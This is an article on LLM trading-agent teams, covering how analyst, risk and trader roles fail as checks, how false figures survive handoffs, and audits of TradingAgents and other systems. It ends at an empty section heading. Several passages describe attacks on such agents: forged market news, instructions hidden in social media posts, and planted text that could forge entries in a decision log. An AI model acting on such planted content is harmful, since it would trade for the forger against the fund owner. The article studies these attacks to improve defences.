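# Analyst, Risk and Trader Agents in One Pipeline: Role Separation, Error Propagation and Oversight

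## What a team of trading agents is, and what separate roles are meant to do

A trading agent is a program, built around a large language model, that reads information about a market and turns it into orders to buy or sell. Older automated systems mostly predict a price or a return from numbers. A trading agent can also read news, company filings and social media posts, keep notes on earlier decisions, write out its reasons for a trade and adjust after seeing the result. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature up to 30 September 2026 and counts 80 studies of systems that issue tradable decisions and are tested in some way against market conditions.

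Some of these systems use one agent for everything. Others copy the organisation of a trading firm: analyst agents read the data, researcher agents argue for and against a purchase, a trader agent proposes an order, and a risk agent approves, changes or rejects it. Human firms separate these jobs partly to catch mistakes. It is harder to say whether separating them among language models also catches mistakes, and the answer depends on details that an organisation chart doesn't show.

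In such a team, an agent is a language model with a role, instructions and tools, such as a search engine, a price database or the ability to run code. Other agents or programs act on its output. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Papers on financial pipelines use it more loosely, often including a role that reads one message and writes one reply.

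The backbone model is the language model that an agent runs on. A role is mostly text placed in front of that model, so a "trader" and a "risk manager" may be the same model with different instructions. In its comparison of team structures, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model for the analysts and a larger one from the same family for the trader and risk manager. A handoff is the message that passes one agent's result to the next, and a pipeline is a chain of agents connected by handoffs.

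### One decision, from news item to order

In an invented example, a fund has $2 million, and its owner allows at most 5% of the money in any one company. Shares in one company, Norvale Pumps, trade at $50. One morning a news site reports that Norvale has won a $40 million order.

The news analyst agent reads the item, looks up Norvale's annual revenue of $500 million, and writes in a short report that the order equals 8% of a year's revenue and that the outlook is positive. Other analysts report on the price chart, the company's accounts and the mood on social media. Two researcher agents receive all the reports. One is instructed to argue for buying and makes a case about growth. The other is instructed to argue against buying, and points out that the share price has already risen this week and that Norvale will need three years to fill the order.

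The trader agent reads the reports and the debate and proposes to buy 3,000 shares for $150,000. This would put 7.5% of the fund into Norvale, above the owner's 5% limit, so the risk agent cuts the purchase to 2,000 shares, or $100,000. An ordinary program sends the order to the broker.

By this point, the news item appears in the trader's rationale only as a phrase such as "strong order intake". The risk agent has a proposed position, a reason and a limit. It cannot tell from these whether the order existed or was worth $40 million.

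### Two reasons for splitting the work

One reason to use several agents is division of labour. In *TradingAgents*, a widely used simulation of a trading firm, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that clear roles break a complex task into smaller, manageable ones. Each role can then have the tools that suit it. For example, a sentiment analyst gets search tools for Reddit and X, and a technical analyst runs code that calculates price indicators.

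Separate roles can also keep the context short, meaning the text a model reads when it produces an answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes how a single agent in a loop resubmits its whole history every turn, so the total amount of text the model processes grows with the square of the number of turns. Late in the task, most of that text concerns steps the agent has already finished or got wrong. A news analyst that starts afresh with each company avoids much of this repetition.

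The other reason is control, which means that nobody approves their own proposal. This rule comes from accounting and finance, where the clerk who enters an invoice does not also sign the payment. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* lists "segregation of duties" among its control activities. Reid and colleagues apply the rule to agents, so that no single agent can both initiate and approve a consequential action. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives programmers the same rule: "the one who produces should not be the one who approves". *L3M* (2026), a design for agent software, builds in some of this separation. An agent can grant permissions to agents that it creates but never to itself. In one arrangement, the agent that builds a program cannot run it, and the agent that runs it cannot alter it.

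Dividing labour and providing a control are independent reasons for separating roles, though people easily confuse them because both lead to a diagram with several boxes. Four analysts with four different tools divide the labour, but they provide no control because none of them judges another's work. When one copy of an agent proposes and another approves, no labour is divided, but the arrangement has at least the outward form of a control.

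The two aims can conflict. Division of labour favours handing the next agent a brief summary, which keeps the context short, but control may require the material that the summary left out. A risk agent that sees only one paragraph from the trader is cheap to run and easy to keep on task, but it is poorly placed to discover that the paragraph is wrong. A checking agent can still work from a short context if it contains the right material. In Afoud and Wu's design, for example, a verifier reads only the work and the specification it should meet, never the transcript behind it.

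### When a second role is a real check

A check is a step that can detect an error and stop or correct it. An agent that runs after another is a check only if it has its own evidence, makes different errors from the agent it reviews, and can block that agent's output.

A risk agent needs evidence that doesn't come from the trader agent. Suppose the trader agent proposes buying 1,600 Norvale shares and writes that this brings the holding to 4% of the fund. It has left out 1,000 shares that the fund already owns, so the true figure is 6.5%. A risk agent that reads only the trader's message compares 4% with the limit of 5% and wrongly approves the trade, even though its reasoning is sound. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes the same weakness in checks made of fixed rules: if the agent under examination supplies a false context, the rule reliably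 returns a false verdict. In that design, either other components confirm the decisive facts or the check collects them itself. For Norvale, that means reading the holding from the broker's records.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) describe a pipeline they built for financial reports. Its reviewer agent receives no source documents, so it can check only whether a report is consistent with itself.

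A risk agent can catch an analyst's error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose the risk agent has full access to Norvale's accounts. The debt table shows 310,000, in thousands of dollars, so the company owes $310 million. The analyst misses the words "in thousands" and describes Norvale as almost free of debt. The risk agent, which runs on the same backbone model, misreads the table in the same way and confirms the analyst's figure, even though it has the evidence and the power to refuse.

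If two models each misread 10 filings in 100 and their errors are independent, both will misread about 1 in 100. If their mistakes coincide completely, both will misread 10 in 100, and the second reading adds expense but catches no errors. Errors are correlated when two models make mistakes on the same items more often than independent models would. Reid and colleagues name a shared base model, shared training and shared prompts as sources of common blind spots. They also describe a conformity bias, in which models trained to be agreeable tend to move towards an answer that other agents have already given. Using a different base model for the risk agent may therefore not be enough if it reads the trader's conclusion before producing its own.

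A gate is a check, often written in ordinary code, at a handoff or just before the order. One argument for using a gate is that ordinary code fails in different ways from a language model. A gate that multiplies shares by price and divides by the value of the fund will not overlook a word in a table heading. But as Afoud and Wu point out, a gate passes any error that its rule does not cover. The 5% gate would allow a purchase based on a forged news story if the purchase was small enough.

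A risk agent may find an error and still change nothing if the trader agent can overrule it. Suppose the trader agent proposes an order for 3,000 shares and the risk agent writes "exceeds the limit, reduce to 2,000 shares". If the pipeline returns this as a comment, the trader agent can answer that the opportunity justifies an exception, and the program sends the order for 3,000. Afoud and Wu require the controller, the code that decides which step runs next, to enforce the verdict, so that the model that produced the work cannot treat it as advice. Similarly, supervisory guidance for financial institutions, in the copy that Better Regulation publishes, tells supervisors to assess whether independent control functions have "sufficient resources, authority and stature".

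Giving one agent too much authority causes a different problem. In the first version of the Norvale story, the risk agent blocked the purchase of 3,000 shares and rewrote the order for 2,000. This made it the final decision-maker, because its order went to the market without another check. If it had written 20,000 by mistake, no other agent would have caught the error. Limiting the risk agent to accepting or refusing orders avoids this problem, as does placing a gate after it.

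A human supervisor has to meet the same conditions. Someone who receives only the agents' summary and an approval button can block an order, and will probably make different mistakes from a language model, but has no evidence beyond what the agents passed on. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks human approval last of five forms of verification, below automatic tests and a second model's judgement, and labels it supervision rather than a check. That ranking seems harsh for a supervisor who has time to open the filing, but it is about right for one who has to approve fifty orders an hour. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can work faster than reviewers can meaningfully examine their work.

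### What can go wrong at a handoff

Norvale can end up wrongly in the fund by three routes, and each calls for its own remedy.

An agent may pass on an honest error. If a news item reports a $40 million order and the news analyst writes $400 million, the order appears to equal 80% of annual revenue. The researchers build their arguments on that figure, and the trader sizes the purchase accordingly. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, in which the next agent accepts an erroneous output as valid input and the consequences often broaden at each step. This requires no attacker, and Singh and Pawar stress that it can happen when every agent follows its instructions faithfully. Someone who compares the analyst's report with the original news item will find the mistake.

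A requirement may also get lost. Suppose the owner has forbidden purchases in the week before a company publishes its results. The first agent receives this instruction but summarises only the facts about Norvale, and the trader agent buys two days before the results. Every figure in every report is correct, so checking the reports against their sources would not reveal the breach. Only comparing the order with the owner's original instruction would. Xiao and colleagues use the term "telephone effect", after the children's game, for the way long exchanges in natural language lose or distort details. One countermeasure is a structured handoff, a form with a fixed field for each thing the next agent needs. If the field for the results date is empty, the pipeline can stop and request the date, whereas with free prose the next agent could guess it.

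Finally, an agent may accept a planted falsehood. Suppose the news item is a forgery that someone put online to raise the price. The analyst copies the $40 million accurately and calculates the 8% correctly, so comparing the report with the news item would reveal no error. Only a separate source, such as Norvale's own announcement to the stock exchange, would expose the forgery. Na and colleagues distinguish attackers who plant content on websites that the agents read, which requires no access to the system, from attackers who tamper with an agent's prompt from inside the pipeline. Planted content can also include instructions to the model that reads it, hidden in a social media post, for example.

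The three cases may look identical to a supervisor who sees only the finished order, because each shows a moderate purchase of Norvale with a sensible reason.

### How researchers measure results and damage

Researchers usually begin with a backtest, a simulation of a trading strategy on past prices. If a strategy starts with $10,000, buys 200 Norvale shares at last March's price of $50, sells them a week later at $53 and pays $20 in costs, the backtest ends with $10,580, a gain of 5.8%. The simulated order does not affect the past prices. Language models add another problem, called lookahead bias. If a model's training text covers last March, the model may have learned what happened to Norvale, so its prediction can be partly memory. To avoid this, Na and colleagues test only on dates after their models' training data ends.

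The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the variability of its returns, which analysts normally measure as a standard deviation. If a strategy earns an average of 12% a year with a standard deviation of 16%, and safe government bills pay 4%, its Sharpe ratio is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5. With the same average return and half the variability, the ratio would be 1.0. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) cautions that the ratio can be unstable over short periods, when a few unusual days are enough to move both the average and the variability.

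Neither number measures how far a mistake travelled through the team. To measure this for honest errors, researchers can insert wrong figures on purpose and calculate the survival rate, which is the share of inserted errors still present in the final output. If a researcher alters 50 figures in the analysts' reports and 20 of the false figures remain in the final reports, the survival rate is 40%.

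The usual measure of an attack is its success rate. Suppose an attacker wants the system to sell Norvale, and a test covers 100 trading days. Without an attack, the system would have sold on 30 of them. Na and colleagues exclude those days because the attacker has nothing to change. If the attack turns 21 of the remaining 70 decisions into sales, the attack success rate is 21 / 70, or 30%. The rate counts each of these sales equally, no matter how much money the fund loses on it.

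## TradingAgents, a simulated trading firm

The risk agent in the Norvale example compared one order with one limit. In TradingAgents, designed by Xiao and colleagues, three risk agents debate the trader's decision before a fund manager agent makes the final one. Later researchers have both copied and attacked this design. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes it as the most widely used academic design for trading agents. In October 2026, TradingAgents' code had more than 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

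### The roles

Four analysts start at the same time, each on a different kind of data. A bullish and a bearish researcher then debate the analysts' findings. A facilitator agent sets the number of rounds, picks the side that prevailed and records the result. The trader decides what to do, when and on what scale. Three risk agents (risk-seeking, neutral and conservative) discuss that decision under their own facilitator, and the fund manager makes any final adjustment.

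| Role | What it reads | What it writes | Can it block an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals analyst | Financial statements, earnings reports, insider transactions | Report | No |
| Sentiment analyst | Social media posts, sentiment scores | Report | No |
| News analyst | News articles, government announcements, economic indicators | Report | No |
| Technical analyst | Prices, trading volumes, indicators calculated from them | Report | No |
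| Bull and bear researchers | The analysts' reports and each other's arguments | Debate in free text | No |
| Debate facilitator | The debate | The prevailing view, as an entry in the shared record | No |
| Trader | The analysts' reports and the outcome of the debate | A decision with a written rationale | Only by not proposing it |
| Three risk agents | The trader's decision and rationale | Debate in free text, with suggested adjustments | No, they advise |
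| Fund manager | The risk agents' debate | The final decision | Yes |

The bear researcher is instructed to argue against buying, so it objects whether conditions are good or bad. The trader can therefore learn from the content of its objections but not from the fact that it objected. This makes its objections less informative than those of a critic who was free to agree.

### Reports in a shared record

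Xiao and colleagues designed the communication between agents to avoid the telephone effect, the loss of detail in long exchanges. Each agent files a finished report in a shared record, the "global state", and later agents look up the reports they need. Agents converse freely only in the two debates, and the outcome of each debate enters the record as a single entry.

For Norvale, the bear researcher can therefore read the news analyst's report directly instead of relying on the bull researcher's paraphrase. The protocol keeps a report unchanged after the analyst files it, but does not fix anything the analyst left out or got wrong. If the report turns a $40 million order into $400 million, every later agent can retrieve the false figure.

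The reports are also looser than the word "structured" suggests. A log that Xiao and colleagues print for one decision about Apple, dated 19 November 2024, contains prose under headings, with no fields that an agent must fill before the pipeline continues. When the sentiment analyst's search of Reddit returned nothing that day, the analyst wrote that this might reflect a quiet week or a gap in the data, and the pipeline continued.

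### Which models serve which roles

The published design uses two classes of OpenAI model. "Quick-thinking" models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, fetch data, summarise it and turn tables into text. A "deep-thinking" model, o1-preview, reasons at length before answering and handles analysis, report writing and decisions. Xiao and colleagues assign deep-thinking models to the analysts, researchers and trader, but do not specify a model for the risk agents or the fund manager. One decision takes 11 language model calls and more than 20 tool calls.

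This division assigns a cheap model to a step where mistakes can affect the later analysis. If a quick-thinking model turns Norvale's debt table into text and drops the words "in thousands", the deep-thinking analyst may never receive them.

### Does the risk team check the trader?

The three conditions for a check are separate evidence, different errors and the authority to block.

Xiao and colleagues describe the evidence available to the risk agents in two ways. In their account of the workflow, the risk agents look up the trader's decision and the accompanying report. Elsewhere, they say the team weighs volatility, liquidity and the risk that a trading partner defaults, which would require data from outside the trader's report. The Apple log fits the narrower description better. All four analysts use tools to fetch data, but the risk agents use none. The risk agents quote figures from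 the analysts' reports, such as Apple's gross margin of 46.21%, so they see more than the trader's conclusion, but they don't check those reports against the underlying data.

Two figures in the log show why that matters. The first is the relative strength index (RSI), which compares a share's recent gains with its recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100, usually over 14 days. Traders often take a high value as a sign that the price has risen too fast. The technical analyst reports an RSI of 100 for 5 November and infers a strong upward movement. But the price data in the log begins on 4 November. If the tool used only those prices, the RSI for 5 November is based on a single daily change, and any single gain, however small, gives a value of 100. The risk-seeking agent treats the high readings as momentum, the conservative agent treats them as a warning of a fall, and the neutral agent sees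 some merit in both views, but none of them asks how many days of prices were used to calculate the RSI.

The other figure is a sentiment score of 0.54 for 15 November, which the sentiment analyst calls significantly positive. The summary of the retrieved data gives a count of 2 for that day, apparently the number of items scored, and the counts for the whole fortnight add up to 34. The analyst's report omits these counts. The risk-seeking agent then cites the day as a peak in social media sentiment, and the fund manager lists "strong investor confidence" among its reasons to buy. Each agent repeated the conclusion with less of the evidence for it, though none misquoted another.

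It is harder to establish whether the risk agents make different errors from the trader, because their model is unknown. The design generally uses deep-thinking models for decisions, which would put the risk agents on the same model as the trader. The three risk agents have different instructions about how much risk to accept. This can make them disagree about whether to buy now or wait, but it gives none of them a reason to doubt a figure that all three have read. They also see the trader's decision before they form a view, which exposes them to the conformity bias that Reid and colleagues describe.

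The fund manager makes the final decision, and no later step checks it. In the workflow that Xiao and colleagues describe, the fund manager reviews the risk team's debate and changes the trader's decision. Wang and Saxena credit the risk team with the power to override risky behaviour, but only through messages and debate.

In the Apple log, the fund manager agrees with the recommendation to buy. The neutral risk agent had suggested stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. The fund manager cites them as reassurance but sets no price at which to sell. Neither the fund manager nor any of the risk agents mentions a number of shares, a position limit or what the firm already holds, so no one could use this record to make the comparison that stopped the oversized Norvale order.

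The single demonstration day shows that the pipeline can run from start to finish without anyone checking a figure against its source or an order against a limit. One day is not enough to show how the team usually behaves.

### The published design and the current code

Xiao and colleagues released their code only after the last version of the paper, so someone who installs TradingAgents gets a different system from the one tested in the paper. Wang and Saxena examined the code as it stood on 3 October 2026. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to look for each control in three independent runs, and confirmed the main findings with a separate pattern search and a second reading of the source. They did not run the programs, so their audit could miss behaviour that appears only when the programs are running.

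The paper's system issues signals to buy, sell or hold. The current code returns a rating on a five-step scale and has no path for sending orders to a broker or a simulated exchange, although the documentation describes one. The fund manager's approval therefore has no direct effect on the market. Anyone who wants to connect the rating to a brokerage account has to write that connection and decide whether to include a check that can block orders.

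The code has a field for a stop-loss price, which a model fills in, but the code doesn't act on it. If the agents buy Norvale at $50 and write "stop-loss: $46", they will still hold the shares when the price falls to $45, unless the deployer has written code to sell them.

The code now also has a decision log, which keeps the model's text from earlier decisions so that later runs can learn from it. A fixed marker separates the entries, and a model can reproduce that marker in its output. If planted text led an agent to write the marker followed by an invented past trade, the next run could treat that trade as real. The default model has also changed, from the OpenAI models of 2024 to GPT-6 Sol.

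Wang and Saxena audited six other released trading systems in the same way. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a cap on losses outside the language model. QuantAgent's code doesn't include the risk agent that its paper describes.

The design's slowness also limits it as a safeguard. Wang and Saxena measured a median of more than 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents in its fastest configuration. That delay hardly matters to an investor who trades once a day, but it means the risk team cannot stop a loss that develops within a minute.

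### A three-month backtest

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on prices from 1 January to 29 March 2024. They compared it with buying and holding the shares, and with four trading rules based on price patterns, such as a short-term average crossing a long-term one. The returns below cover the whole period and are not annualised.

| Share | Buy and hold | Best of the five comparisons | TradingAgents | Sharpe ratio of TradingAgents |
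|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.23% | 2.05% | 26.62% | 8.21 |
| Google | 7.78% | 7.78% | 24.36% | 6.39 |
| Amazon | 17.1% | 17.1% | 23.21% | 5.60 |

The largest fall from a peak was also small, between 0.91% and 2.11%. For each share, at least one of the simple rules had a smaller fall, though with far lower returns.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The description of the test names Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, but the results cover Apple, Google and Amazon. The annualised returns do not match the formula Xiao and colleagues give. Under that formula, a 26.62% gain over a quarter compounds to about 157% a year, but the results table lists 30.5%. The Sharpe ratios are also extraordinarily high, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, since they regard anything above 3 as excellent. They rechecked the sequence of decisions, found no mistake in the calculation,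 and attribute the ratios to a period in which the strategy had few setbacks. Three months is a short time in which to distinguish skill from a favourable period.

The returns, whatever their size, don't show whether separating the roles helps, because none of the five baselines uses a language model. A single agent with the same data and tools might have done as well as the whole firm, or better. Xiao and colleagues also call the risk team "pivotal" and attribute the small losses to debates among its agents, but they never run the system without the team or otherwise measure its separate effect.

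### Removing agents one at a time

In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026) removed agents from a seven-agent team of their own design. Technical, quantitative, qualitative and news agents examine each company. A sector agent then compares the company with others in its industry and revises its score. A macro agent assesses the economy, and a portfolio manager agent gives each share a final score out of 100.

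Each month the system buys the shares with the highest scores and sells short an equal number with the lowest, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Market-wide movements then largely cancel out. The test covers 100 large Japanese companies from September 2023 to November 2025, a period that starts after the training data of the model, GPT-4o, ends. Miyazaki and colleagues ran each configuration 50 times because the model's answers vary somewhat between runs.

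The main question was how detailed an analyst's task should be. In the coarse version, the technical agent receives a year of daily prices and the quantitative agent receives raw lines from the accounts. In the fine-grained version, ordinary code first calculates the measures a human analyst would use, such as the RSI or the ratio of debt to equity. The other agents work the same way in both versions. With all agents present, the fine-grained team had the higher median Sharpe ratio in four of five portfolio sizes, for instance 0.84 against 0.65 with 20 shares. With 10 shares its ratio was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

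The comparison changes two things at once, the instructions and the amount of arithmetic left to the model. Miyazaki and colleagues partly acknowledge this by crediting the quality of the prepared inputs as well as the model's reasoning. The result gives builders some reason to have code do the arithmetic before an analyst agent starts to write.

Removing agents gave a less expected result. The table shows the range of changes in the Sharpe ratio across the five portfolio sizes when one agent was absent. A plus sign means the team did better without that agent.

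| Agent removed | Fine-grained team | Coarse team |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | −0.66 to +0.13 | −0.52 to +0.40 |
| Quantitative | +0.20 to +0.48 | +0.24 to +0.46 |
| Qualitative | +0.16 to +0.50 | −0.45 to +0.26 |
| News | +0.12 to +0.29 | −0.75 to −0.26 |
| Macro | +0.15 to +0.36 | +0.05 to +0.41 |

In the fine-grained team, removing any agent except the technical one improved the ratio at every portfolio size. Miyazaki and colleagues conclude that most of the agents may add noise or repeat what others supply. Removing the news agent made the coarse team do much worse but the fine-grained team slightly better. Its contribution depended on what the other agents delivered, so a builder can't assume that a role useful in one team will be useful in another.

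All 50 runs replay the same 27 months, so the significance tests show that a difference exceeds the random variation in the model's answers, but not that it would recur in other years. Miyazaki and colleagues list the short history, the single model and the single market as limitations of their study.

They also estimated how much of each analyst's report reached the sector agent by measuring how similar the two texts were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The technical agent's similarity rose from 0.397 in the coarse team to 0.419 in the fine-grained one, while the figures for the quantitative and qualitative agents barely changed. They interpret this as a sign that technical findings were passed on better, but the rise is small, and similar wording does not prove that a finding was passed on correctly. Each agent's output also had to fit within 100 Japanese characters, which left very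 little room for evidence.

This study cannot provide the test that TradingAgents lacks, because its team of agents has no risk agent and Miyazaki and colleagues did not remove the sector agent or the portfolio manager, the two roles that revise other agents' scores. The Sharpe ratio would also be an incomplete measure for a risk agent. An agent that prevents one ruinous order in ten years may slightly reduce returns in the other years, and its effect would probably look like noise in a 27-month test.

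### What fifteen systems do with their inputs

Even a risk team that met all three conditions would have trouble with the forged Norvale story if every source it consulted repeated the forgery. Some protection has to come earlier, where information enters the pipeline. Wang and Saxena looked for such protection in the papers behind fifteen trading systems, selected from 127 candidates. Two evaluators separately scored each paper against a fixed list of features and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings.

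Their list contains four controls on incoming information. *Provenance* means recording where an item came from, when it appeared and how the source was authenticated. *Corroboration* means that at least two independent sources must confirm an item that could move the market before the system trades on it. *Structured aggregation* means combining several channels of analysis by a set procedure, such as voting or ranking. *Curation* means that people select the inputs or the design restricts which outside data can enter.

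None of the fifteen papers documents provenance or corroboration. Six document structured aggregation: TradingAgents, TradingGroup, FinRobot, QuantAgent, FLAG-Trader and ContestTrade. Two, Alpha-GPT 2.0 and StockAgent, rely on curated or simulated inputs. The remaining seven describe none of these four controls. The ratings cover only the papers, and a running system may have controls that its paper doesn't mention. In the code audit, FinMem and FinAgent each earned partial credit for input controls, though their papers had earned none.

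The credit TradingAgents gets for the debate between its researchers seems generous, because the debate contains no vote or ranking. In the Apple log, the two researchers dispute what the analysts' figures mean but accept the figures themselves. If a forged order reached Norvale's news coverage and then social media, the news analyst and the sentiment analyst would both report good news, and the debate would start from two reports that looked like independent confirmation. Wang and Saxena similarly argue that such mechanisms filter out noise and disagreement more than deliberate misinformation.

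They also tested what a language model does when this protection is missing. Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each managed 300 shares through a series of market snapshots. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of those cases and the other two models sold in all of them, nearly always the whole holding.

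Luna and DeepSeek then received other bad news, with a prompt that imitated a team in which analysts summarised the snapshot and a risk manager urged the trader to protect capital. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each headline, and Luna in at least 20. This was one model reading one prompt, so it is weak evidence about a real team with separate agents. But it does show that a cautious risk manager can be a poor safeguard against false bad news, because selling looks prudent and a call for prudence encourages the trade the forger wants.

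Recording the source would be of limited help. Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices, including a fake press release about the technology company Emulex in 2000 and a false report of explosions posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in 2013. The hoaxes arrived through a press release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts, so a system that checked only the source's name would probably have accepted all four. Luna sold every time after the Emulex press release. After the Associated Press message and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, it usually held its shares, and in most of those answers it wrote that the news needed confirmation.

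## How a wrong figure becomes a finished report

An error made by the first agent in a pipeline reaches the next agent as a finding from its own team, so the next agent has less reason to doubt it than to doubt the hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed, which came from outside.

In a workshop paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Singh and Pawar, whose reviewer agent has no source documents, followed such errors through four agents. They found that 58.4% of the false figures survived a check at the end of the pipeline, compared with 16.2% when there was a gate at every handoff. Part of that difference is due to how they set up the comparison, and one of their best-known numbers probably does not mean what it seems to.

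### Four agents and 346 false figures

The pipeline's agents work in sequence. A researcher gathers facts, an analyst calculates with them, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer approves the report. Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), a public set of financial questions. The full set has 10,231 questions about 40 US public companies, each with an answer and the supporting evidence from the company's filings.

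Natural errors are hard to trace because nobody knows beforehand where they are, so Singh and Pawar inserted their own. After the researcher agent finished, a program searched its output for numbers and changed two or three per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points, but did not change years. A fixed random seed made the changes repeatable, so the same errors could go through different versions of the pipeline.

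### From a number to an approved sentence

In Singh and Pawar's example, the researcher agent passes on a false cost figure. The analyst agent calculates a growth rate from it, the writer agent builds a narrative around the growth rate, and the reviewer agent approves the text.

Suppose Norvale spent $200 million on materials last year and $210 million this year, a rise of 5%. The researcher wrongly reports this year's figure as $260 million. The analyst calculates correctly from that figure and reports a rise of 30%. The writer has one page for the whole company, so it leaves out both dollar amounts and writes that runaway material costs threaten Norvale's profits. The reviewer sees that this follows from the analysis and approves it.

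Anyone with the filing could have caught the error in the researcher's output by looking up one number. Catching it in the analyst's report requires looking up two numbers and repeating the division. The writer's sentence contains no numbers, so a reader must first work out which figures it is based on. A trader agent that receives the sentence has a reason to sell but nothing to check it against.

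To measure this loss, Singh and Pawar used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge and a program that matches numbers to look for the 346 errors in each agent's output. The judge found 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The program found 91.9% in the researcher's and 67.1% in the reviewer's. In the final output, 23.7% of the errors were found by neither method.

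Singh and Pawar also list how many errors followed each path of being found or missed. Adding up those counts shows that at least one method found about 98% of the errors after the researcher, 84% after the analyst, and 76% after both the writer and the reviewer. Errors became harder to find when the analyst calculated with them and when the writer turned the results into prose, but the reviewer's approval made almost no further difference.

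The abstract calls this loss nearly irreversible, which is too strong. Both methods missed 102 of the errors at some stage, and at least 30 of those reappeared later. The rates may also mix two kinds of loss, since a method can miss a false figure because the wording obscures it or because the writer left it out. An omitted figure may leave a gap in the report, but it no longer misleads anyone directly.

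### What a model can notice without the source

Singh and Pawar also gave four other models the researcher's output, where the errors are easiest to find, but not the true figures. The models' results varied widely.

| Model | All errors found | Altered dollar amounts found | Altered percentages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
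| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

Every model did better on percentages than on dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar explain that a large shift in a percentage often looks implausible, while a large company could easily have earned or spent somewhat more than it did. A careful reader will notice if Norvale's profit margin jumps from 9% to 20% between two paragraphs, but material costs of $260 million look ordinary at a company with revenue of $500 million.

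The models also tended to miss the same errors. Gemini and DeepSeek missed the same 45 of the 346, about twice the 23 expected from their separate miss rates if their misses were independent. A plausible false number is hard for any model to catch when it has nothing to compare the number with.

Singh and Pawar describe Qwen's 87.0% as a structural ceiling and project that the model would find only 60% to 65% of the errors after the last stage. However, 87.0% is just the best result among the models they tried, and they did not measure the 60% to 65%. A stronger model might detect more contradictions between numbers, but it could not recover Norvale's true costs from a text that doesn't contain them unless it had memorized the accounts in training.

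### Moving the check forward

For the main test, Singh and Pawar ran the same errors through the pipeline with no check, with one check at the end, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs.

| Arrangement | Errors that survived, of 346 | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 210 | 60.7% |
| Check at the end | 202 | 58.4% |
| Gates at all three handoffs | 56 | 16.2% |

The gates are ordinary code and don't call a language model. Each compares the figures in a handoff with reference values and allows a difference of up to 2%. If a figure fails, the gate attaches a note to the text and instructs the next agent to use the corrected value. The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds, while a single agent took three to five seconds.

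Random variation cannot explain the gates' advantage. 163 errors survived in the pipeline with no check but not in the one with gates, while only 9 did the reverse. With gates, 96 of the 140 reports were free of inserted errors, compared with 28 without. The other 44, almost a third, still had at least one false figure. For a fund that acts on whole reports, this share is more useful than the survival rate.

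Almost four in ten errors disappeared even without a check, since later agents sometimes drop or repair what they receive. The survival test, in which only 210 errors survived in the unguarded pipeline, does not fit perfectly with the detection test, in which at least one method found 264 errors in the final output. The two tests must differ in their runs or in what they count, so comparing rates within each test is safer than comparing them between tests.

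Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the arrangements differ in more than timing. The gates could instruct the next agent to change a figure, whereas the end check could not correct anything, so any error it detected stayed in the report and counted as a survivor. Even a perfect detector in that position would have had a poor survival rate. The end check left eight fewer errors than no check at all, a difference that could easily be variation between runs. There were also three gates and only one end check. A fairer test would move a single gate from one handoff to another, keeping its powers the same.

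In trading, a late check can block an order without repairing the report. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) separates verification before execution, during execution and after the task is complete, and notes that verification after completion can help with audits and learning but can no longer prevent harm. A finished report about Norvale has not yet done any harm, because the order comes later. A check that found a mismatch between the report and the filing could therefore still block the order. The fund would then miss a possible purchase or, in a worse case, keep shares it needed to sell. Singh and Pawar did not test an end check that can block orders, so their 58.4% is a poor guide to how one would perform.

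### The price in report quality

Reports from the gated pipeline scored 3.93 for quality, compared with 4.44 for the alternative. Singh and Pawar trace most of the loss to errors that the gates suppressed without getting the right number into the report. This happened in 32.7% of the cases the gates caught. Only 0.4% were false alarms, in which a gate flagged a correct figure.

The gates detected 76.9% of the errors in a form that a later agent could act on, but the report ended up with the correct value for only 54.0%. In the Norvale example, the gate would mark $260 million as wrong and tell the analyst to use $210 million. If the analyst drops the cost figure instead, the growth rate disappears and the writer's argument is incomplete. Singh and Pawar propose inserting the correct value directly into the next agent's context, so that the correction does not depend on the agent following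 a note. They expect this to recover much of the quality but have not tried it.

The score is also a doubtful measure because the evaluator judged internal consistency without access to the true figures. In Singh and Pawar's example, a fluent report built on an invented $71.2 billion could therefore score higher than one that had rightly removed the figure and left a gap. They argue that comparing each number with the filing would reverse the ranking. That is plausible, given how many more reports were free of inserted errors. But a report with missing figures is also worse for someone who has to make a decision from it, so removing false figures and supplying correct ones should be scored separately.

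### What the 89.3% measures

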